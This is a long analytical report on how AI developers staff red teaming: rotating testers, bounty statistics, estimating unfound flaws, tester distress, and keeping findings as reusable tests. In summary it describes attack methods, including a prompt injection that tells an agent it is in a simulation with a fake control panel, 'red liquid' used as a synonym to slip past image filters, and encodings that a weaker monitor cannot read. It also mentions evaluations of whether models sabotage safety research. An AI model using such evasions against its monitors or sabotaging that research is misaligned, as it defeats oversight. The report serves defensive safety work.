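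Maillart and colleagues argue that each person brings particular skills and a way of thinking, and finds it much harder to continue after exhausting what these can uncover. A different person can start again with other ideas. Programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. They therefore advise companies to put their effort into recruiting newcomers instead of keeping people who have already done well.

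The data don't fully support this advice. Large companies with big websites probably attract more researchers and also have more bugs, so the number of researchers may not explain the number of bugs found. And someone who stopped after five bugs may still have had plenty of ideas but left for better pay elsewhere.

A small group of testers also submits a large share of the reports. Walshe and Simpson found that HackerOne's top 100 users had submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 reports, and the top five alone almost 10%. On the rival platform Bugcrowd, the top ten hunters had contributed to an average of 118 programmes each, so they had a lot of general experience but had often been newcomers. Their success therefore may not be a reason to keep the same testers. A developer looking for new testers should probably look for people like them, who have broken many other systems and are new to the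 developer's own.

### What higher rewards did at Google

A change in Google's bounty allowed a more careful comparison of old and new participants. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the six months after the increase with the period from January 2023 until the increase. Their data covered 957 bugs from 487 researchers. As a check, they used two other Google bounties whose advertised rewards had stayed about the same.

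Google's reviewers marked 4.7 reports a month as exceptionally good, up from 1.5, and top-tier bugs rose by three a month. The other two bounties showed no significant change of this kind. Total bugs also rose, from about 35 a month to 48, but that increase disappeared when Wang and colleagues left out Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty in October.

Veterans, meaning anyone who had sent the programme a report before the increase, found a good part of the additional high-value bugs. They may have been able to find such bugs all along but not thought it worth the effort. If so, testers in a standing pool who seem to have run out of flaws to find may just need a reason to look for harder ones.

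Most newcomers never find a valid bug. The number who joined each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Most of this group had not come from Google's other bounties. They may have been professionals who switched from other companies' programmes, although Wang and colleagues had no data on their backgrounds.

The study can't show whether veterans find more bugs than equally skilled newcomers, because testers in both groups chose whether to take part and how hard to work. Its data also end just before AI tools changed bug hunting in 2025.

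### How often two people find the same bug

Replacing one tester with another would achieve little if testers mostly found the same flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measured this overlap using 25,358 reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. It counted a bug as rediscovered if a second person reported it independently.

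In the versions that ordinary users run, only 8.6% of Chromium's vulnerabilities and 9.3% of Firefox's had more than one recorded finder. The overlap in what hunters can find is probably larger, because nobody can rediscover a bug once it is fixed, and a hunter who knows someone else has claimed the reward may not report it.

Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the first report. Atefi and colleagues conclude that people find a limited pool of bugs quickly, while others can stay hidden for a long time. This makes it unfair to compare the newcomers at a launch with the regulars a year later, since the newcomers could find the easy bugs before anyone else.

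Outsiders and employees also found different kinds of bugs. In Firefox, employees most often reported bugs in a component that speeds up JavaScript, while outsiders most often reported bugs in the one that handles the structure of web pages. The browsers' own staff knew the code as well as any standing pool could, and outsiders still complemented them. But the outsiders also had different incentives, so their unfamiliarity with the code may not fully explain the difference.

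Both experienced and new testers may miss the vulnerabilities that attackers use. Outsiders reported relatively few vulnerabilities in the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often, but Atefi and colleagues could identify only 18 exploited Firefox vulnerabilities, too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Overlap between testers' findings can also help a developer estimate how many flaws remain, using a method from ecology called capture–recapture. An ecologist estimates the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which discusses the method's use on links between mathematical statements, Eick and colleagues brought it to software inspection by treating each inspector's list of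 defects as a catch.

Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws. If that tester finds half of all flaws, then the 15 are half of the total, which must be 30. In general:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / flaws on both lists = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two testers have found 25 different flaws between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about five of the estimated 30 remain unseen. The Chapman estimate, a common correction for small samples, gives a total of 29.5.

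The calculation assumes that the testers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Testers who think alike break the first assumption. If the same two people had learned their methods from each other and found 14 of the same flaws instead of 10, the estimate would drop to 300/14, or 21.4. Together they would have found 21 different flaws, so the developer would conclude that practically none remain. Flaws that vary in difficulty also make the estimate too low, even if the testers have never met, because both will find the easy ones.

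The estimate can also be too high. If the developer asks one tester to concentrate on text and the other on images, they may find only three of the same flaws, which raises the estimate to 100. The estimate also rises if staff don't notice that two reports describe the same flaw.

For a long-lived pool, the greater risk is an estimate that is too low. Its members work on the same system for years, may read the same old reports and, in OpenAI's network, can discuss red teaming with one another. Over time, they are likely to report more duplicates and fewer new flaws, even if the model is no safer. If a developer applied the formula to two of its regular testers, their findings could overlap because of shared habits, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the model is nearly flawless.

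A better check is to bring in an outside tester who has not seen the pool's findings. If that tester finds 12 flaws and the pool already knew about nine of them, the pool has found roughly 75% of the flaws such a person can find. The regulars can use the other three to see where they have not been looking.

Even this estimate leaves out flaws that none of the testers could have found. *STADS* (2018) adapts ecologists' methods for counting undiscovered species to automated software testing, and can also estimate how much more testing is needed to reach a given level of confidence. But its statistical guarantee applies only to "detectable" vulnerabilities, so it doesn't cover flaws that the testing method can't reveal.

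### Who succeeds against AI models

Success in AI contests is as uneven as in software bounties. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a three-week contest on Gray Swan's Arena in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

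The top 50 testers averaged about 150 successes each and the others about 2.5, a ratio of about 60 to one. But the top 50 also made about 60 times as many attempts each. If the two top-50 lists contain mostly the same people, those people were no more likely than anyone else to succeed on a given attempt. They either just made more attempts or chose harder targets.

Persistence matters more as models get harder to break. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which 127 people attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and a more robust version of it. About 1.5% of attempts succeeded against the ordinary model and 0.4% against the robust one. At that lower rate, a tester who stops after 18 attempts has about a 7% chance of succeeding at least once.

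In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a public site with AI hacking challenges, between February 2024 and March 2025. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. The average was 128 attempts, mostly because of a few extremely active people, one of whom made 37,698. People who automated at least some of their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for people working by hand. But people who could automate attacks may also have been better testers to begin with.

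A developer that recruits a hundred random newcomers should expect most of them to contribute little, but recruiting them may still be worthwhile because one may have an unusual idea. In the Arena contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. Each of the four groups with the widest reach came entirely from one person. In the most successful group, the attacker told the AI agent that it was in a simulation with a fake control panel, which worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A pool without that person might have missed this attack, although a developer that had recruited the contest's most active participants might have found all four.

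These results don't show whether experienced testers find more than new ones. Dziemian and colleagues mention that participants' experience varied, but they compare models and types of attack, not beginners and experts. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by whether the testers were expert red-teamers, specialists in another field, crowdworkers or members of the public, but not by whether they already knew the system.

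The kind of experience also affects what testers look for. In interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), professional red-teamers said they looked for ways a model fails, while hobbyists often wanted to make it obey. A pool of only professionals might miss what a determined hobbyist would try.

AI may soon make experienced testers' efficiency less valuable. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. Its attacks succeeded substantially more often than those written by people on scenarios from the Arena contest. People may still find "novel scenarios or classes of attack" that the model would miss, according to the paper. If models like GPT-Red take over the refining of known methods, human testers will mainly contribute new ideas, which is where the case for newcomers is strongest.

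### When a new model resets the search

A software bug usually stays fixed, but retraining a model against a jailbreak may only make the jailbreak less likely to work. Each new model also changes what every tester has to look for. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, since 344 of the attacks were included because they had beaten the older model. Even so, the new model clearly stopped many of the old attacks, though not all.

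Testers can often apply what they learn about one developer's models to its next ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier Arena contest, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. This favours returning testers, although a newcomer with a list of the old attacks would share some of that advantage.

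The people interviewed in 2023 saw attack methods stop working from one week to the next, yet none of them doubted that red teaming would continue to succeed. They seem to have relied on their ability to invent new methods, a skill they could have applied to any model.

The decay law probably applies less well to AI than the finding that different people discover different flaws. If a new model in month 6 completely reset the search, a year of testing would yield 2 × 6^0.6 finds instead of 12^0.6, or about 32% more. The real increase should be smaller because some old attacks still work and developers often keep the same safeguards.

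In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no decline in the success rate. Participants could score repeatedly by using one template against many models and scenarios, so this isn't good evidence that models have an endless supply of different flaws. A bounty would probably have paid for the template once, and the developer would have tried to fix the problem.

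### Rules for rotating testers

A developer with a standing pool can limit shared habits by changing who is in it:

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the same testers** | They know the system and lose no time learning it | Their ideas become more alike |
| **Recruit new testers for each launch** | Each group brings new ideas | Every group has to learn the system from scratch |
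| **Replace a third of the pool each year** | Everyone serves three years, so newcomers can learn from regulars | Newcomers may also learn the regulars' habits |
| **Move testers between products** | They keep their general skill but face an unfamiliar system | The developer needs several products that call for similar skills |
| **Add newcomers at each major new model** | They arrive when there is most to find | The developer has to vet people just when it is busiest |

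The last rule fits the software evidence best. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing researchers' attention to major updates, possibly by raising rewards temporarily, because new bugs are most likely then. Regular testers could handle the minor updates in between, when their knowledge of the system is most current.

Newcomers should work alone for their first few days, before they read any old findings. They will spend some of that time on flaws the pool already knows about, but the developer needs those duplicates for a capture–recapture estimate. A bounty that pays only for the first report of a flaw discourages duplicate reports, so the developer loses this information.

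Maillart and colleagues also criticise using a bounty mainly to select a permanent team, as Uber set out to do in 2016. They expect people with no hope of a job to take part less, which would shrink the crowd that made the bounty useful. The worry is reasonable but applies less to fields with few qualified people. Virologists with security clearance are harder to replace than people who are good at jailbreaks, so a developer should probably rotate its biology experts more slowly.

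### An experiment with two products

A fair test has to separate familiarity with a system from talent, which is hard when developers invite back their best testers. A developer with two products could solve this by having every tester be experienced with one and new to the other.

For example, a developer could recruit 60 people and randomly assign half to test its homework tutor and half to test its travel-booking agent. After 40 hours of testing, the developer updates both products. Everyone then spends 20 hours testing each product, in random order, working alone and with the same access. The developer can compare each person's results on the familiar and unfamiliar products, adjusting for one product being easier to break.

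Assigning testers to targets is practical. In the test reported in *IH-Challenge*, each person attacked ten assigned combinations of a system and a task type, and most combinations had 17 attackers. Measuring effort is harder. To estimate it in a two-month bounty, Anthropic counted the intervals in which each tester sent at least one query, and calibrated the interval length against a survey of participants, who it warned may have overstated their hours. The same method would work here, although it misses time spent thinking.

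Judges who don't know who sent each report would then sort the reports by flaw and rate how serious each flaw is. The developer should compare the average number of flaws each person finds and the number of different flaws that groups of ten find together, because experienced testers could lead on one measure and new testers on the other. An earlier Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), estimated how effective each tester was and counted their attempts. Doing both here would help distinguish skill from persistence.

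The experiment should be repeated after a minor update, after a major update and with a completely new model. If familiarity helps after minor updates but not with new models, the developer should replace its testers when it replaces the model. If experienced testers find more flaws individually but groups of new testers find more distinct flaws between them, the developer should use a mix of both. Running an automated attacker on the same versions would also show which flaws only the human testers found.

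## Fatigue and harm among testers

A tester who reports fewer flaws than last month may have trouble concentrating, may be upset by the work, or may no longer expect to earn anything from it. These problems need different remedies. A day off can restore someone's concentration, but it won't help much if they have nightmares about the material or haven't earned anything for two months.

Ahmad and colleagues list lost productivity and psychological harm among the risks of red teaming, but they don't measure either. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects. A few studies have appeared since, most of them small.

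### Concentration during a session

A maths teacher testing an AI homework tutor probably reads every reply closely in her first hour. By the fourth, she may miss one that gives away the answer in the middle of a hint. No published study appears to have measured whether AI testers miss more flaws as a session goes on.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group that faces strong prejudice there, to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to express that prejudice. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10 on average. They gave this rating only at the end, so it can't show whether their concentration declined. But 14 of them wanted more time, and most improved markedly after their first success, so over 45 minutes practice probably helped them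 more than tiredness hurt them.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 professionals who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI models. The nine who did red teaming worked with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Among all 67, those who worked longer stretches tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43). Nine red teamers are too few to show whether this pattern applies to them, but if it does, poor sleep could affect the next day's testing.

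Testers can also become hardened to harmful material, and one person told Zhang and colleagues that this could cloud their judgement. A hardened tester might still notice a dangerous reply but rate it as low risk. The number of findings would then stay the same, but the ratings would become less reliable.

### Distress from the material and the role

Kim and colleagues also measured participants' distress before and after the task, on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose sharply, with an average increase about 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants became less confident that other people valued their group, although their own self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants. They had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have reacted worse.

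The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of acting as an attacker from the effect of reading insults about oneself. It also measured distress only immediately after the task, and no participant later reported that it had lasted. A chemist who tests questions about solvents may not feel similar distress. Developers need people from stereotyped groups for this testing because these testers notice prejudice that others miss. Participants also said the work gave them a sense of agency, so excluding them for their own protection would be a poor solution.

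Red teamers have to produce harmful material as well as read it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes red teaming different from content moderation. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew the learner wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text.

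One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors wrote, then used what they learned in testing. The researchers found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. If this is common, the testers a developer most wants to invite back may also be the most at risk. But Pendse and colleagues note that the red teamers in an earlier Anthropic project felt positive about their tasks.

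### Evidence from content moderators

The most similar workers whom researchers have studied in larger numbers are content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and found that 25.9% had questionnaire scores indicating probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

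The questionnaire may overstate how many had PTSD. In a smaller American sample, five of 19 moderators passed the same threshold, but only one was diagnosed with PTSD in a clinical interview. The interviewers still found more severe symptoms and more current mood disorders among the moderators than among 26 data labellers and technical support workers. A developer that gave its testers this questionnaire should expect false alarms but shouldn't dismiss high scores.

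*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found moderate to severe distress in 24.4% of respondents. Pendse and colleagues cite 93.1% from earlier research, but Spence and DeMarco give 34.6% when summarizing the work they set out to replicate.

The findings of the two moderator studies seem to conflict on whether more exposure does more harm. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours a day spent on distressing content did not significantly predict symptoms of PTSD or depression. Spence and DeMarco found that people who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than people who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as people who saw it less often.

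Both results could be right if days without any distressing content matter more than shorter hours. Alternatively, people who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing and therefore report daily exposure. Neither study assigned people to different amounts of exposure, so they can't show which explanation is right. Moderators often see images and videos of real victims, while AI testers mostly read text made up by a model, so the moderators' rates of illness may not apply to testers.

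### Months without a finding

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) asked 159 people who looked for bugs in software to rate what made the work difficult. Slow or missing replies from companies ranked first, followed by disappointing decisions about their reports, such as lower rewards than expected. Each carried about twice as much weight as stress and uncertainty, and boredom ranked lower still. One hunter called days or weeks without finding a bug "kind of depressing". Several of the 24 people interviewed kept a full-time job for a stable income.

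These hunters were still active, so the study can't show why others quit, but it suggests that a company could keep more of its testers by answering their emails.

Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* reports a 2026 survey of 198 professional security testers, in which 51% named the pressure to report a bug first as their main frustration with bounties and 98% preferred contract testing. Cobalt sells contract testing and surveyed only members of its own tester community, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about testers in general. The complaints are more believable because they match the earlier study. The same testers also complained about late payments and disputes over severity, according to Help Net Security's *Bug bounties are broken, and the best security pros are moving on*.

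Waiting times may be getting longer for many hunters. HackerOne (2026) reports that the backlog of valid reports awaiting a fix grew by 131%, although companies resolved critical flaws faster. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's CEO, predicts that it will become harder to earn money from routine bugs as automated tools find them (Zorz, 2026). Total payouts on HackerOne still rose by 26% in the first half of 2026. If the money moves towards harder bugs, it will probably go to people who can afford to work longer between rewards.

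None of these surveys focused on people who look for jailbreaks. Those testers may have even less reason to persist, since almost nobody who entered Anthropic's public challenge earned anything. Ahmad and colleagues expect jailbreaks to take more effort as models become more robust, so testers paid only for results may go unpaid for longer.

### Hours under each arrangement

A standing pool doesn't necessarily involve either more or less exposure than a campaign or a bounty:

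| Tester | Time spent testing |
|---|---|
| **Member of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network** | As little as 5 to 10 hours a year |
| **Average active participant in Anthropic's two-month bounty** | About 16 hours |
| **Successful participant in Anthropic's public challenge** | 50 hours on average, within eight days |
| **Median red teamer in Zhang and colleagues' survey** | 15 hours a week, or about 690 hours in a 46-week year |

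The median red teamer works more hours in a week than a network member's minimum for the whole year. UK AISI does not publish its testers' hours, but its continuous work with OpenAI and daily contact with Anthropic at critical times suggest that some of them work hours much closer to those in the last row. Harm also depends on the subject being tested, and ten hours on child abuse may do more damage than several hundred on network security.

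A campaign packs the work into a few weeks, and the developer may then lose touch with the testers. A tester whose nightmares begin a month later may have nobody at the company to call. A pool can spread the hours over a year and offer help throughout, and its managers may notice changes in a tester's mood or behavior. But its members face the same kind of material again with every new model.

Bounty hunters can stop whenever they like, and many value that freedom. But they aren't paid for weeks when they find nothing, and the developer may never learn that the work has upset them. A pool whose members work limited hours seems safest for disturbing subjects. For a fixed list of chemistry questions, unpaid time is probably a bigger problem than distress.

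### Protective measures

Informed consent lets people refuse the work but doesn't make it less upsetting. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about offensive content, let participants stop at any time with full pay, and had people trained in counselling psychology watch for distress. Participants' distress still rose sharply. Consent also needs to be specific. Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had misjudged the job when they started and wanted clearer warnings about the content and its effects.

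The moderator studies give mixed support for limiting hours. Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily limits even though hours did not predict symptoms in their data. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest also trying days with no disturbing material. Such days are easy to arrange for a standing pool but hard to fit into a two-week campaign.

Pendse and colleagues suggest rotating testers between subjects, an idea from social work, where people may tire less when their cases vary. They also recommend debriefing sessions like those actors use to separate themselves from a role. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested them on red teamers. Rotation may also bring fresh ideas, although a specialist such as a virologist can't easily switch to testing for hate speech.

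The evidence for counselling is modest. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used support services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from contact with other people's suffering, but not significantly less general distress. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators who received resilience training from their employer, TaskUs. Secondary trauma stayed about the same over roughly a year, while burnout scores rose slightly. The researchers also worked for TaskUs, and because the study had no control group, it can't show whether the moderators would have got worse without the training.

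Counselling may work better if testers trust it. Moderators who worried about confidentiality had worse results on all three of Spence and DeMarco's measures. Gauthier and colleagues found more severe symptoms among moderators who had told fewer people about their work. That could be because distressed people withdraw from others, but the finding is still a good reason to review the non-disclosure agreements that testers sign. At almost no cost, a developer could state in the contract that testers may discuss what they saw with a therapist and how they felt with anyone.

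Some measures reduce the exposure itself. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that using prepared prompts was reassuring because somebody else had thought of them. Automated attackers could take over more of the repetitive work. For moderators, blurring images reduced negative feelings in some studies, but blurring is little use to a tester who has to judge text. Savio and colleagues describe another experiment in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and the experienced ones reported more stress.

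Paying testers for their time solves the problem of unpaid effort. No study cited here tests whether it also reduces distress, and it could encourage people who need the money to continue when they should stop. Kim and colleagues avoided this by paying the full amount to anyone who stopped early. A bounty could similarly pay a modest fee for a documented week of serious attempts, even if they all fail.

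### Telling a tired tester from a harder model

When testers find fewer flaws, they may be tired, they may have already found the easy flaws, or the model may be safer. A very large change is easier to interpret. Tiredness can't plausibly explain the 40-fold increase in the time UK AISI needed to find biology jailbreaks, but it could explain a 20% drop in a pool's findings over three months.

To tell whether a tester is finding fewer flaws because she is tired or because the model has become harder to break, a developer needs a record of every attempt, including failures, with the tester, model version, subject, time, and hours already worked that day and week. Suppose a tester used to make 20 attempts an hour and 10% succeeded, so she found two flaws an hour, but now she finds one. If she still makes 20 attempts but only 5% succeed, the model may have become harder to break. If she makes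 10 attempts and 10% still succeed, she has probably slowed down. These figures are only a clue, because a harder model may require longer conversations, and a tired tester may make careless attempts at her usual speed.

A better test of concentration is to mix saved conversations with known flaws into the work at random times. The conversations don't change, so if testers miss more flaws in the fourth hour than in the first, the model can't be the reason. The same conversations can show whether testers have started rating serious flaws as minor.

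The developer can test whether the model has changed by asking the pool to attack an older version that its members have not attacked before, but whose difficulty is known from other testers' results. If they do unusually badly on the old version too, the problem is probably with the testers. If they do badly only on the new version, that version is probably harder to break. Rested newcomers and an automated attacker can provide further checks, although the developer may have trained the new model against that attacker.

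None of this would detect distress in someone who keeps working well. To detect that, the developer needs short, voluntary questionnaires before and after sessions and again some weeks later. It should also ask testers who leave why they are leaving. In Savio and colleagues' study, 180 of the 311 moderators had no data at the final stage, and the researchers could not tell who had quit, who had joined too recently and who had ignored the survey. The answers should go to someone who has no say in which testers the developer invites back, because otherwise the most distressed testers will have a reason to say they are fine.

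## What is remembered from one round of testing to the next

Testers record some of what they learn in a round of testing as findings, collections of attacks, and evaluation sets, which are test prompts with a way of scoring the replies. The rest is skill that stays in their heads, such as knowing which excuses tend to work on a model or when to give up on an idea.

The maths teacher may have tried 30 tricks on the homework tutor and reported the one that worked. Anyone can repeat that trick from her report. But she may not have mentioned that the tutor nearly gave in when she said her homework was due in five minutes. If she doesn't come back, the next tester will have to discover that weakness again.

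| | Who has the written findings | Who has the skill | What is easily lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaign** | The developer | Testers, who leave at the end | Failed attempts and near misses |
| **Standing pool** | The developer, and sometimes the testers' own organisation | Testers whom the developer can call back | Whatever a departing member never wrote down |
| **Bounty** | The developer, for the reports it receives | Participants, many of whom it never hears from | The methods of people who came close but reported nothing |

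A developer can use its logs to recover some of what testers did in earlier rounds, because the testers used its systems. The logs contain what the testers typed, but usually not why.

Knowledge also disappears when the developer's own staff leave. One employee may be the only person who remembers why the company judged a certain reply acceptable, or who reads a tester's emails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that they have had to contact people they knew at AI companies to get their findings noticed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. If even his organisation depends on personal contacts, one resignation at a developer could set back a partnership even when all the testers stay.

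### From a tester's prompt to a reusable test

A campaign can still leave a lasting result if the developer turns its findings into tests that staff can run without the testers. OpenAI did this in 2023 with DALL-E 3. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 turned users' requests into prompts for the image generator.

After the testers found gaps, OpenAI chose some of the problem areas and, according to Ahmad and colleagues, used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the testers' own. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked how ChatGPT handled each prompt. ChatGPT passed if it refused the request or rewrote it to comply with the rules before DALL-E 3 drew anything.

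Staff could then repeat the test on new versions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives "easy comparisons across model versions" as one reason for building its evaluations. The card names early users' requests and synthetic prompts from GPT-4 as their main sources and doesn't mention the testers' seeds. Both accounts can be true if some of the synthetic prompts started from those seeds.

OpenAI also used fixed sets of images to compare versions of the classifier that detects sexual content. On a set of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the original classifier caught one and the final version caught 50. On a set from red teaming, the original already scored 98.4, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, and later changes raised the score only to 98.8. On images from early users, the score rose from 63.7 to 85.1, so the classifier had far more room to improve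 on those images than on the red teamers' images.

The most useful result of a campaign is sometimes a new question to ask about later models. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, which represents data using letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a message that another model could decode. Staff can ask the same question about any later model, even if the testers' original prompts no longer work.

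OpenAI has not published results from rerunning the DALL-E 3 tests on later image models, so it is unclear how long the tests stayed useful. Before releasing its language model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests to check that its safeguards still covered all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had trained Astra on similar jailbreaks. If it had, the improvement would be smaller against new ones.

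### What saved tests miss

DALL-E 3's testers got past its filters with visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for "blood". A set of prompts that all mention blood would not reveal this weakness. Using GPT-4 to generate variants may not help much, because a model given violent prompts will probably write more that sound violent.

An automatic grader that reads only the text could also miss the problem, since a request for red liquid looks harmless. OpenAI took visual synonyms as evidence that it needed several layers of protection, and it added a classifier that examines the finished image. An evaluation should examine the image too where it can. Relying on text can also cause false alarms, as OpenAI found when its text filter flagged prompts that produced harmless pictures.

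Language models have a similar weakness. UK AISI points out that an attacker could communicate with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A collection of past jailbreaks written in English would not test for this.

Saved tests also become too easy. OpenAI had to replace most of the hacking challenges it had collected years earlier because its models could solve them. It chose 63 new ones that GPT-5.3 Codex rarely solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. If a test is published, a model may also have seen the answers in training. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, OpenAI built another version from 20 flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026.

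These are tests of ability, but a collection of jailbreaks becomes less useful in much the same way. Once every new model refuses everything in it, staff can still use it to notice when an old flaw returns, but not to tell which of two models is safer. Someone has to keep adding attacks that still work, and a standing pool can supply them all year. A developer that relies on campaigns can also keep its collection current if each campaign contributes new seeds and an employee is responsible for maintaining it.

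### What the 40-fold increase measures

A continuing team can compare models from different companies by one standard, which is hard when each company designs its own campaign. Davies says his team at UK AISI took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

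The institute's best-known comparison is the 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a biology jailbreak between two models released six months apart. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, an expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the later model took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, which worked about as well as the public one.

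The safeguards improved a great deal between the two models, but the roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to break them, from 10 minutes to seven hours, is not a precise measure of how much. The expert found a published jailbreak that worked on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model. If nobody had published the first jailbreak, the expert might have needed an hour to invent it, and the increase would have been sevenfold. The comparison also covers only two models, and a different expert might have broken the second in three hours or in 15.

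Changes in the team's skill or access make the figure even harder to interpret. Suppose a team needs two hours to break model A in January and eight hours to break model B in July, so B seems four times as hard. If the team's methods have improved enough by July that it could break A in one hour, B is actually eight times as hard. If the team could also read the reasoning of B's monitoring model, and would have needed 16 hours without it, B is 16 times as hard for an attacker with ordinary access. The figure can also overstate B's difficulty. If the team's best tester resigned in March, B may have taken longer partly because she wasn't there.

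AISI doesn't say whether its experts had the same access to both models. Unequal access has complicated its comparisons elsewhere. When it tested whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not GPT-5.5's or GPT-5.4's, and OpenAI advised caution about comparisons that relied on that reasoning.

The biology figure does not seem to have been updated directly. AISI had not announced a second trends report on its blog by late November 2026. Its newer results, six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, are for cyber misuse. If cyber safeguards used to be broken within 10 minutes, like those in Davies's non-biological example, they may have improved considerably, but he doesn't say which categories that example covered.

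Expert time is also becoming a worse measure of effort as testers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert might now spend 20 minutes starting a program that runs for days, so counting only the expert's time would miss most of the effort.

Cost may be a better measure because it can include both labour and computing. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models, all tested under identical conditions. Prices change too, so comparing models by cost over several years would require retesting an old model from time to time.

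### Why developers keep separate records

A jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so each company could learn from the others' findings. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found little evidence that this happens. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts. The systems' reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields and used different categories for the same kinds of harm. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each company.

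Many of the forms also omit details that developers need to reproduce a flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model's version, and how and where the user reporting the flaw accessed it. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A regression test based on such a report might pass because staff ran it on the wrong product.

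Other findings are never recorded in a usable form. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, where they can flag a bad response but can't explain the method that produced it.

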